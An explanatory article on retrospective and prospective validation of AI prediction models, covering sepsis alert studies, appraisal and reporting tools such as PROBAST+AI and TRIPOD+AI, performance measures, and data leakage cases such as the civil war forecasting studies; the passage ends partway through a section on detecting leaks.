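# Prospective and retrospective validation of AI capability claims

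## What separates a retrospective test from a prospective one?

Validation tests a prediction system against the facts to see how well it would do its intended job. In a retrospective validation, investigators score the system on cases with outcomes known before the test began. In a prospective validation, they first fix the system, its inputs and how they will analyze the results, then wait for the outcomes. Retrospective tests are quicker and cheaper because the records already exist. However, old records can contain clues to the outcome, and a system that picks up those clues will do well on old cases but worse on new ones.

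*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test for a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves a patient's chances. Every hour, the program estimates the risk that a patient in one of two San Diego emergency departments will develop sepsis within the next four hours. A neural network computes the risk from vital signs, laboratory results and similar data. If the score is in an uncertain middle range, a language model also searches the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. The team tuned the program on records from September 2023 and tested it retrospectively on records from October to December. It caught 72.1% of the sepsis cases, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct. In the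 prospective test, from 1 May to 15 June 2024, the program ran on patients as they arrived. It ran in silent mode, so it computed alerts but no nurse or doctor saw them. It caught 70.8% of the cases, and 58.2% of its alerts were correct.

The two results are close, and with only 139 sepsis cases in the live run, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The results could have differed more, because the program in the live run had to read notes while patients were still in the department, when the notes may be half written.

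A *predictor* is any input the system uses, such as a blood pressure reading or a sentence in a note. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a feature. The *outcome* is the fact the system tries to predict, in this case whether the patient develops sepsis. The *prediction moment* is when a user would ask the system for its answer, and a predictor belongs in the test only if it exists by then. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model used before surgery to estimate the risk of death in the 28 days after it. Such a model must not use anything that staff measure during or after the operation.

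Leaving the moment of prediction vague can greatly change a test's result. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals, updates its score throughout a patient's stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model's second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis set in, but 0.62 when they used every prediction separately. A nurse cannot know whether the current score will turn out to be the highest of the stay, so the lower figure is closer to what she has to work with. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026)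 found a smaller drop between the two methods at four other health systems, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.72–0.83.

A *capability claim* states that an AI system can do a task to a given standard under given conditions. "The program detects sepsis" is too vague to test. A testable version is "Running hourly in these two departments, from two hours after a patient's first assessment, the program catches at least 70% of sepsis cases, and more than half of its alerts are correct." The conditions also determine which failures count. The San Diego study included only patients whose risk score passed 0.5 at least once, so its 70.8% does not count patients with sepsis whom the network never rated that high as misses.

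### Three properties under one word

"Prospective" has no settled meaning. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007) lists three usages in medicine. Some researchers call a study prospective if it follows people forward in time, others if the data were collected after the idea for the study, and others if the information about people's exposures did not yet exist when the researchers selected their cases. STROBE advises against relying on the word and recommends describing exactly how and when the data were collected.

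For AI systems it helps to take the word apart into three properties:

- **Unknown outcomes.** When the system answers, the outcome does not yet exist (or, for a diagnosis, nobody has yet established it). It therefore cannot have found its way into the training data or the inputs.
- **Live inputs.** The system receives its predictors as they stand at the prediction moment, with the gaps, delays and errors that later tidying removes.
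- **A fixed analysis.** The investigators have settled the version of the system, the cases that count, the cut-off for an alert and the measure of success. They cannot try variants until one looks good.

Earthquake scientists have run tests with all three. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes one in which a working group asked seismologists how many earthquakes they expected in California between 2006 and 2011. The organisers had set many bins of place, time and magnitude beforehand, and the seismologists gave a number for each. They could use only data from before 2006 and could not adjust their forecasts afterwards.

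Many tests have one or two of the properties and lack the rest. In Italy, modellers submitted eighteen five-year forecasts to a similar experiment that began on 1 August 2009. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) scored these forecasts on past earthquakes. The forecasts were fixed, but the modellers could have known the outcomes. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, warn that modellers in this position may tailor a model to the known data without noticing. A good score in such a test is therefore weak evidence. A bad score is stronger evidence, because a forecast that fits badly even on earthquakes its maker could look up is flawed, unless the older data are poor.

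Whether a test uses live inputs is a separate question from whether its outcomes are already known. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a test at a hospital in Michigan of a fixed model that predicts a bowel infection patients catch in hospital. The team ran the model on 26,864 hospital stays as they happened, and its AUROC was 0.767. They later ran the same model on data for the same stays from the hospital's research database, and the AUROC was 0.783. Only the source of the inputs had changed, so this kind of comparison can measure the effect of using live inputs. The difference here was small and not statistically significant, so it does not prove that live inputs lowered this model's performance.

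A study can also have new patients and live inputs but no fixed analysis. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to estimate whether the child will need surgery for an obstruction. On images held back from the team's original collection, the AUROC was 0.90. On patients who came to the clinic from August to December 2020, it was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was a difference in file format, because the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team converted the new images and made some smaller changes, the AUROC on the same patients rose to 0.85. The 0.85 comes from live data, but the team found the fixes by working on those same patients with the outcomes in hand, so a further test was needed. On another group of new patients, the retrained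 model reached 0.91.

The study by Wong and colleagues has "prospective" in its title and is a milder case. The Epic model computed its scores in real time, every fifteen minutes, so it used live inputs and the outcomes were still unknown. But the team analyzed the data in July and August 2025, months after the last patient, and used them to set each site's alert cut-off so that the model would catch 60% of the cases. These cut-offs ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100. A hospital switching the system on could not know its own cut-off in advance, so the study's false-alert rates rely on somewhat better information than the hospital would have on the first day. The AUROC uses no cut-off, so it is unaffected. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which would have been hidden from them in a silent run like San Diego's. The team acknowledges that the alerts may have changed clinicians' orders for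 cultures and antibiotics, which are part of how the study defined sepsis.

### Internal and external validation

Tests also differ in where their cases come from. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, use *internal validation* for any evaluation on the same data source that developers used to build the model. The crudest version tests the model on the same cases it learned from. When Collins and colleagues did this with small samples of trauma patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. Better methods test the model on cases that were not used to build it. Developers can hold back a random part of the data, or they can use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, repeat until every group has served as the test,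 and average the results.

*External validation* applies the finished model, unchanged, to data that played no part in its development, typically from another place, period or setting. The kidney model's 0.90 was an internal result, and its 0.50 was an external one. External validation can still be retrospective, because the data could be ten-year-old records from a different hospital.

The phrase "validation set" means different things in different fields. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising medical prediction models, point out that in medicine it usually means data used only to evaluate a model, while in computer science it usually means data held back to tune the model's settings before a final evaluation on a separate "test set". A validation score in a machine-learning paper is therefore probably inflated by tuning, while one in a medical journal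 usually is not. Collins and colleagues dislike even the word "validated", because it suggests that a model has passed a test. Performance varies between hospitals and over the years, so no single study can establish how well a model works.

### Measures of performance

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) work through the common performance measures using a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The results below use a cut-off of 10%, meaning that a woman counts as high risk if her estimated probability is 10% or more.

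| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Model says high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Model says low risk | 20 | 296 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here (414 + 296) / 894, or 79%. It is misleading when one outcome is rare. At one site in the Epic study, 1.8% of patients had sepsis, so a program that never raised an alert would have been 98% accurate.

*Precision*, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 414 / 578, or 72%. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model detects, here 414 / 434, or 95%. Either measure is easy to maximise alone. The kidney model that flagged everything had a recall of 100% and a precision of 26%, which was the share of obstructed kidneys in the group.

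Precision also depends on what counts as a false alert. Under Shashikumar and colleagues' scoring rule, an alert on a patient with sepsis is correct if severe sepsis appears anywhere among the program's five most likely diagnoses. An alert on a patient without sepsis is false only if severe sepsis ranks first. Applying the rule therefore requires already knowing whether the patient has sepsis. Read literally, it also leaves some false alerts out of the count, so nurses would probably have seen a precision below 58%. The rule inflates both the old and the new result, because the live test used it too.

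*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either one is low. For the malignant tumours it is 0.82. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using it, partly because it ignores the true negatives (here the 296 benign tumours that the model rightly rated low risk) and partly because it changes when the labels are swapped. If "benign" is the class to find, the same table gives an F1 of 0.76.

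*Macro F1* deals with the swap by computing F1 for each class and taking the plain average, here 0.79, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. A second formula with the same name averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines them, which gives 0.81 on the same table. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank competing systems differently. A macro F1 score is therefore hard to compare with others unless its formula is given. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds the second version harder to interpret.

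*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It needs no cut-off. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 malignant-benign pairs, and the model gave the malignant tumour the higher estimate in about 91% of them, so the AUROC is 0.91. When the outcome is rare, a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alerts. At the site where 1.8% of patients had sepsis, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.92 but a precision of 20%, so four in five alerts were false.

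*Calibration* is the agreement between estimated probabilities and actual outcomes. Of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the condition. The ovarian model underestimated the overall risk. Its probabilities added up to roughly 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, which is 23% more. The AUROC cannot detect this error because it depends only on the order of the cases. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but put every woman with cancer below the 10% cut-off.

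## What do medicine's rules for prediction models check?

None of these measures can show whether the test data are flawed. An AUROC of 0.91 can come from a real pattern in the patients or from an input that contains the answer. To tell which, a reader has to examine how the investigators ran the study. Medical researchers have written two kinds of guidance to help with this. Appraisal tools help readers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have distorted its results, and reporting guidelines list what investigators should tell their readers.

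The appraisal tool for prediction models is PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents the matching reporting guideline, a 27-item checklist that replaces one from 2015.

A study can satisfy the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still be badly biased. Suppose a team predicts deaths after surgery partly from the number of days each patient later spent in intensive care. TRIPOD+AI asks investigators to report how and when they measured each predictor, so a paper that openly describes this one complies. It fails PROBAST+AI because a surgeon cannot know that number before the operation. Appraisal still depends on reporting, because nobody can appraise what a paper leaves out. Collins and colleagues warn that poor reporting can hide flaws that would harm patients if a hospital adopted the model.

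TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends the checklist to large language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, some of which apply only to certain tasks or study designs. One item is to report the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop the model and to test it. With those dates, a reader can work out whether the test cases, or their outcomes, could have been in the training data. A study can comply even if the two periods overlap, because it only has to disclose the dates.

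### The structure of PROBAST+AI

Wolff, Moons and colleagues published the first version of *PROBAST* in 2019 for researchers who review many prediction studies at once. It had 20 *signalling questions*, each of which flags a possible source of bias. The 2025 version has 34, because it treats the development of a model and its evaluation separately. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company manufactures once but researchers can test many times. Poor development tends to produce a weak model, though the model's low score can still be accurate. Poor evaluation produces a wrong estimate of how good a model is, even when the model is good. The evaluation part matters most for a capability claim.

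Both parts sort their questions into the same four domains:

| Domain | Questions on development | Questions on evaluation | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | 3 | 3 | Where the data came from and which patients the study included |
| Predictors | 4 | 4 | How and when investigators measured the inputs |
| Outcome | 4 | 4 | How and when they established what happened |
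| Analysis | 5 | 7 | Sample size, missing data, data splitting and measures of performance |
| Total | 16 | 18 | |

The assessor answers each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and some questions also allow "not applicable". "Yes" always means low concern. She then rates each domain as low, high or unclear risk, though a single "no" does not require a high-risk rating. Finally, she combines the four domain ratings into an overall one.

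Before any of this, she has to write down what the model is for, including the population, the outcome and the timing. Otherwise she can't answer the questions about timing. For example, a model that runs at admission can't use a list of diagnoses that staff compile at discharge, but a model that checks the hospital's bills can.

The questions come from expert consensus. Moons and colleagues ran three rounds of an anonymous survey, with 95, 144 and 131 respondents, and generally kept a question if at least 80% agreed to include it. A meeting of 26 people then settled disputed wording. In 2019 Wolff and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence about which flaws distort results the most. A high-risk rating thus means that experts see a serious risk that a study's methods distorted its results. It does not show how large the error is, or whether the score is too high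 or too low.

### Five questions that can expose a leak

Five of the evaluation questions concern whether the test gives away the answer. The simplest, question 2.4, is whether every predictor in the model was available at the moment of prediction. In *Appraising prediction research*, a guide to the 2019 version, de Jong, Ramspek and colleagues (2021) call this requirement rather obvious but add that models that break it are not uncommon.

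Question 2.3 is whether investigators assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome. A predictor that satisfies question 2.4 can still fail this one. For example, a model may use smoking status to predict heart attacks, because whether a patient smokes is a fact that exists before the heart attack. But a researcher who fills in smoking status from old charts, already knowing who had a heart attack, may search those patients' charts harder for a mention of cigarettes. The recorded values would then depend partly on the outcome, in a way that a doctor's ordinary notes would not. De Jong and colleagues observe that prospective research usually avoids this problem, because nobody knows the outcome when the predictors are recorded.

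Conversely, knowing the predictors can influence how investigators determine the outcome. Question 3.3 is whether they established the outcome "without use or knowledge of predictor data". A doctor who has seen the model's inputs may lean towards the diagnosis they suggest, and the model will then seem to have predicted it. The risk is greatest when the outcome calls for judgement and small for an outcome such as death.

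Question 3.4 is whether the interval between measuring the predictors and establishing the outcome was appropriate. In a study of a diagnostic model, the disease may appear or clear up if the interval is too long. A study of future illness will miss many of the cases if the interval is too short. A very short interval can also leak the outcome into the predictors, for instance when a doctor who suspects the disease has already begun to treat it.

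Question 4.5 is the only one of the five that mentions leakage by name. It applies when investigators divide their data into a training set and a test set, and it asks for evidence that they avoided leakage. The tool's glossary defines leakage as the accidental inclusion of development data in the evaluation. This could happen if a patient had two hospital stays and the investigators put one stay in each set, or if they filled gaps in the records with averages taken over all patients, including those in the test set.

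This definition is narrow. Machine-learning researchers often use *data leakage* for any information that reaches a system in training or testing but would be missing in real use. For example, a model meant to run at admission might have the discharge diagnosis among its inputs. Even if the team separated the training and test patients perfectly and earned a "yes" on question 4.5, the model's test score would be far too high, because the diagnosis reveals the answer in both sets. Assessors have to catch this kind of leak under questions 2.3 and 2.4 of PROBAST+AI. Neither question uses the word "leakage", so assessors who look only where the tool names it will miss the problem.

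### Review bias and incorporation bias

The ideas behind these questions are older than machine learning and come from research on diagnostic tests. Researchers there compare a test, such as a new scan, with a *reference standard*, the best available way to establish the diagnosis, such as a biopsy.

*Review bias* arises when the person who interprets one of two results already knows the other. A radiologist who knows that the biopsy found cancer will look harder at a faint shadow on the scan. A pathologist who has seen the scan may be more willing to call borderline cells malignant. Either way, the scan and the biopsy agree more often than they would if each specialist worked blind. Question 2.3 addresses the radiologist's error and question 3.3 the pathologist's. QUADAS-2, a tool for appraising studies of diagnostic tests, has equivalent questions, and Wolff and colleagues gave PROBAST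 a similar structure.

*Incorporation bias* arises when the test is itself part of the reference standard. De Jong and colleagues found it in several models that predict kidney failure. These models define failure as an eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, below a certain threshold, and they also use the patient's current eGFR as a predictor. A patient just above the threshold needs only a small drop to meet the definition, so current eGFR predicts failure partly because of how failure is defined. According to de Jong and colleagues, this overlap can make both the predictor's link to the outcome and the model's performance look stronger than they are.

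Unlike the discharge diagnosis, a current eGFR is available when the kidney models make their predictions, and it helps to forecast a later eGFR. The models may therefore score just as well on new patients, as long as the new study defines kidney failure in the same way. External validation will not reveal the problem, which is that a doctor may not learn much from the score about the events that matter to patients, such as the start of dialysis.

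The 2019 version of PROBAST had a separate question on whether the outcome definition excluded the predictors. The 2025 version has no separate question on this, but the words "use or knowledge" in question 3.3 appear to cover it. Prospective tests can fail this question too. The live study of the Epic model may have failed it, because the model's alerts could influence the orders that helped to define sepsis.

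### How well studies comply and assessors agree

Most published models are rated poorly. De Jong and colleagues pooled 50 systematic reviews that had used the 2019 version, covering 2,104 models in 1,510 studies. Ratings of high or unclear risk were common in all four domains, and this changed little over time.

Ratings on the questions about leaks are harder to interpret. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer research, reports them for 152 models. Question 2.2 in the 2019 version is whether investigators assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome. The reviewers answered "yes" or "probably yes" for 48% of the models, found a failure in one, and had no information for the other 51%. Question 2.3 is whether the predictors were available in time. The reviewers found no failures but had no information for 40% of the models. These results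 cannot show that leaks are rare in cancer models, because the papers on a large share of the models gave too little information to tell.

*A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* reports quite different results. Its reviewers judged that 8 of 39 models used predictors that would not have been available in time, and that for 30 of the 39, investigators had not assessed the predictors blind to the outcome. Pancreatitis researchers may be more careless than cancer researchers, or one group of reviewers may have written "no" where the other wrote "no information". The pancreatitis reviewers also used the freedom that the tool allows, since they rated only 18 of the 39 models as high risk on predictors.

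Assessors often disagree about the same study. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six people who had never used the 2019 version apply it to 42 studies of melanoma risk. They rated the first 20 studies with only the published guidance. They then went through every question together, settled their disagreements in two four-hour meetings, and rated the other 22 using a manual based on those decisions. Agreement on the overall rating rose from 0.07 to about 0.48 on a statistic called AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

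Training clearly improved agreement between raters in the outcome and analysis domains, but only negligibly in the predictors domain, which contains the questions most relevant to leaks, those on blinding and availability. The study had only six raters and covered one disease, so it cannot establish that the questions themselves are the cause.

*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* also found low agreement. Kappa, a similar statistic, ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 across the domains and from −0.14, which is worse than chance, to 0.49 on single questions. Kaul, Damen and Wynants found better agreement in 2025 among assessors of covid-19 models. They suggest it helped that the assessors decided in advance how to handle certain questions and held well-structured meetings afterwards. All these results concern the 2019 version of PROBAST, so they may not carry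 over to PROBAST+AI, which has different wording in places. They do suggest that one person's PROBAST rating is weak evidence and that a rating from two or more people who agreed on their rules beforehand deserves more trust.

Better reporting would remove some of the guesswork. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues) presents a scoring system that splits the TRIPOD+AI checklist into 136 elements. Reviewers can use it to measure how complete papers' reporting is and track changes over the years.

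### From old records to a randomised trial

Running the model on new patients can settle some questions that a paper leaves open. For example, if a predictor does not exist yet when the model makes its prediction, its field will be empty in the live system, even though the old records had a value. Medical AI can go through several stages of testing, each showing something the previous one could not.

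A retrospective study comes first, followed by a *silent trial*, in which the model runs live but doctors cannot see its score, as in the live run of the San Diego sepsis program. Hiding the score keeps the risk to patients very low, but some circularity can remain because doctors still see the temperature and blood results that go into the score and may base their diagnosis on them.

Next, a small group of clinicians uses the system in real care. The reporting guideline for this stage is DECIDE-AI (2022). According to Collins and colleagues, it covers the early clinical evaluation of decision support systems, including their safety and *human factors* (how people work with them). An accurate alert is of little use if it arrives while the nurse is away from the screen or if staff have learned to dismiss it.

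The last step is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether patients or wards receive care with or without the system. CONSORT-AI (2020), the guideline for reporting such trials, adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Among other things, investigators should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they selected its input data, how they handled poor-quality inputs, and how staff and the system worked together. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocol, which investigators write before the trial begins.

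PROBAST does not cover this last stage. Wolff and colleagues exclude impact studies, which compare decisions, patients' health or costs between care guided by a model and care without it. They refer readers to other tools for appraising those studies.

Accuracy and benefit need separate studies because acting on a model's warnings can lower its measured accuracy. Suppose a sepsis model raises 200 alerts, and 100 of those patients would develop sepsis if nobody acted on the alerts. In a silent trial, its precision is 50%. If doctors see the alerts, treat early and prevent 30 of the cases, only 70 of the 200 patients develop sepsis. The measured precision falls to 35%, although the model is the same and 30 people are better off. The silent trial gives the fairer measure of accuracy, but only a comparison with patients who had no such system can show the benefit.

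## How does the answer get into the inputs?

The answer often gets into the inputs because people react to an event and their reaction is recorded. Suppose a patient develops an infection and a doctor orders antibiotics. Researchers later download the hospital's records to build a model that predicts infection. Each patient's whole stay is now one row of a spreadsheet, with "antibiotics: yes" in one column and "infection: yes" in another. The model learns that patients on antibiotics tend to have infections, and the test counts each infection it identifies this way as a correct prediction.

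A *post-hoc feature* is a predictor that somebody recorded or worded after learning the outcome, so it can carry information about the outcome into the inputs. Every entry in the spreadsheet is true, but the row no longer shows whether the predictor or the outcome came first.

Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 old cases, 500 of them positive. A post-hoc feature is present in 90% of the positives (450 cases) and 10% of the negatives (50 cases). A rule that calls a case positive whenever the feature is present gets 450 positives and 450 negatives right, so its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.90. Now suppose a user applies the rule at the prediction moment, before anyone has reacted to anything. The feature is absent from all 1,000 cases, so the rule calls every one negative. It gets the 500 negatives right and misses all 500 positives, so its accuracy is 50%.

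A leak can also ruin a model that would otherwise have been useful. If the data also include a genuine predictor that is available in time and is present in 70% of positives and 30% of negatives, that predictor alone gives 70% accuracy. A model trained on both predictors will follow the post-hoc feature whenever the two disagree, because that feature is right more often. In real use, the model treats the feature's absence as strong evidence of a negative and again calls every case negative (assuming the two predictors are otherwise unrelated). Its accuracy is then 50%, when a model trained on the genuine predictor alone would have reached 70%.

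### Eight kinds of leak

Information can leak in other ways too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They sort it into eight types in three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
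| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Scoring the model on the cases it learned from |
| | Shared preparation | Filling in missing values using all the data, including the test cases |
| | Shared selection of predictors | Picking the predictors that work best on all the data |
| | Duplicates | The same case appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate predictors | Predictors the model should not have | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
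| Test cases unlike those in the claim | Temporal leakage | Training on later cases and testing on earlier ones |
| | Related cases | Different samples from one patient appear in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Post-hoc features count as illegitimate predictors. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this category because whether a predictor is legitimate depends on the task, and judging that requires knowledge of the field.

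Sampling bias differs from the other items on the list. Leaving out borderline cases of autism makes a test easier, but it gives the model no information about the cases that remain. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also rests on spurious correlations and inflates the score. It needs a different remedy, since checking predictors will not repair a biased sample.

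They also found 22 papers that had reported such errors in other people's research. Together, these papers identified 294 affected studies in 17 fields. Their earlier preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed 329 affected studies from 20 papers, also in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on the Princeton University website of the same name had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies, 156 of them from a single review in law.

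These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because the survey looked for papers that had already found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read a study's text but not its code. Of the 41 papers on the Princeton list, 14 report studies with no separate test set and only 7 report illegitimate predictors. Illegitimate predictors may be rarer, but they are also harder to spot than a missing test set, because recognising one requires knowing how the data were produced.

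### The civil war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined one field closely. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, an older method that gives each predictor a single weight. A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and they were exactly the four that had claimed complex models were superior. The preprint gives the scores before and after correction:

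| Study | Measure | Complex model | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | AUROC | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | AUROC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | AUROC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 | Accuracy | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

The study by Kaufman and colleagues used post-hoc features as predictors, including the estimated length of the war and whether the rebels wanted to take over the state or secede. Those columns are blank when no war began, so the model could predict war from whether they were filled in. In all, 17 of the predictors leaked. After the correction, the best model did no better than a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before, which is right 97.5% of the time.

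In the 2016 study, the answer got into the inputs when Muchlinski's team filled in missing data. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values there at all. The program that filled the gaps had access to the outcome column, so it gave countries at peace one typical value and countries at war another. For example, its estimates of agricultural exports separated war from peace completely, although the real figures overlap a great deal. The leak helped the random forest, which combines many decision trees, more than it helped logistic regression. A random forest can learn that a narrow band of values means peace, but logistic regression can't because it has only one weight for each predictor.

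Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed this with a simulation that had one predictor and one outcome. They deleted some of the predictor's values and filled them in by the same method. Accuracy on the test cases rose as they deleted more values.

The leak then spread because Colaresi and Mahmood reused the filled-in dataset, as did Wang in a critique of the 2016 study. Neither that critique nor a second one identified the error, and it remained in the code that Muchlinski's team revised in reply.

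The corrected scores remove the evidence that complex models are better than logistic regression. They cannot show that complex models are worse, because the 2016 test set had only 19 outbreaks of war and the 2017 one had only 29.

### Blood-pressure drugs as predictors of hypertension

*Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used health records covering almost everyone in Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension, or high blood pressure. The team built the model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people, 92,512 of whom were diagnosed in 2014. They tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, 60,065 of whom were diagnosed in 2015, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.87. The team calls the second group prospective, although both groups came from one dataset covering 2013 to 2015.

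*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) examines the study's ranking of predictors, in which five of the top six were common blood-pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and amlodipine.

Ye's team excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, but could identify them only if a clinic had recorded the diagnosis. A woman might have been taking lisinopril for high blood pressure without a recorded diagnosis. The model would rate her as high risk, a clinic would record the diagnosis the next year, and the test would count this as a successful prediction even though her doctor already knew she had hypertension.

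How much the leak raised the score is unknown. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUROC without it, but the original paper's corresponding author did not respond when the journal invited a reply. Some of these drugs also treat heart failure, so some of the patients taking them may not have had high blood pressure yet.

### Discharge codes as predictors of death

Hospitals label each stay with standard diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. Coders usually assign them from the complete chart after the patient has gone home or died. Research databases often attach the codes to the stay without a date or time. A team building a model to predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital may therefore include a code for a cardiac arrest that happened on the last day. The model will learn that patients with this code often die, although the code does not exist on the day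 of admission.

Less obvious codes leak the answer too. A cancer code may refer to a tumour that the patient had on arrival but doctors only found on the fifth day. US hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission, but coders add that mark afterwards too, using knowledge the admitting doctor did not have. Codes from a patient's earlier stays are safer because they already exist when the new stay begins.

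Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues measured a similar leak in records of covid-19 patients. They predicted admission to intensive care with and without mechanical ventilation as a predictor. Patients usually go on a ventilator only after they reach intensive care. Removing this predictor lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the precision from 49% to 17%.

### The Epic sepsis model before treatment begins

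Wong and colleagues point out that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, often before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's performance came from the period after doctors had begun to act.

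Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model scored each patient every 20 minutes, and the researchers took the highest score in each of three periods. The shortest period ended at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). They calculated precision and recall using the hospital's own cut-off for an alert.

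| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model's precision of 5% is about what a hospital would get by raising alerts at random, since 4.9% of patients had sepsis. This row matters most to doctors, because in 85% of the sepsis cases they had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

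The leak explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less information to use early in a stay. Roughly, this loss of information explains about 0.09 of the Epic model's fall, and its use of doctors' orders explains the remaining 0.06.

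The scoring method may also have lowered the figures. The median patient with sepsis met the definition after 5 hours, while the median patient without it stayed for 86 hours. If the scores of patients without sepsis counted until discharge, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score, which could explain an AUROC below 0.5.

Performance drops much less with the second version of the model. When Wong and colleagues also scored it only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each of four health systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients with sepsis it detected, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. These lead times may make the model look better than it is, because if an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the study would count the model as ahead of the doctor.

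### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct check is to compare the time each predictor came into existence with the time of the prediction. This would catch the discharge codes and the length of a civil war. It requires the right timestamp. For example, a blood test has a time when the nurse drew the sample and a later time when the result reached the record, and the check should use the later one.

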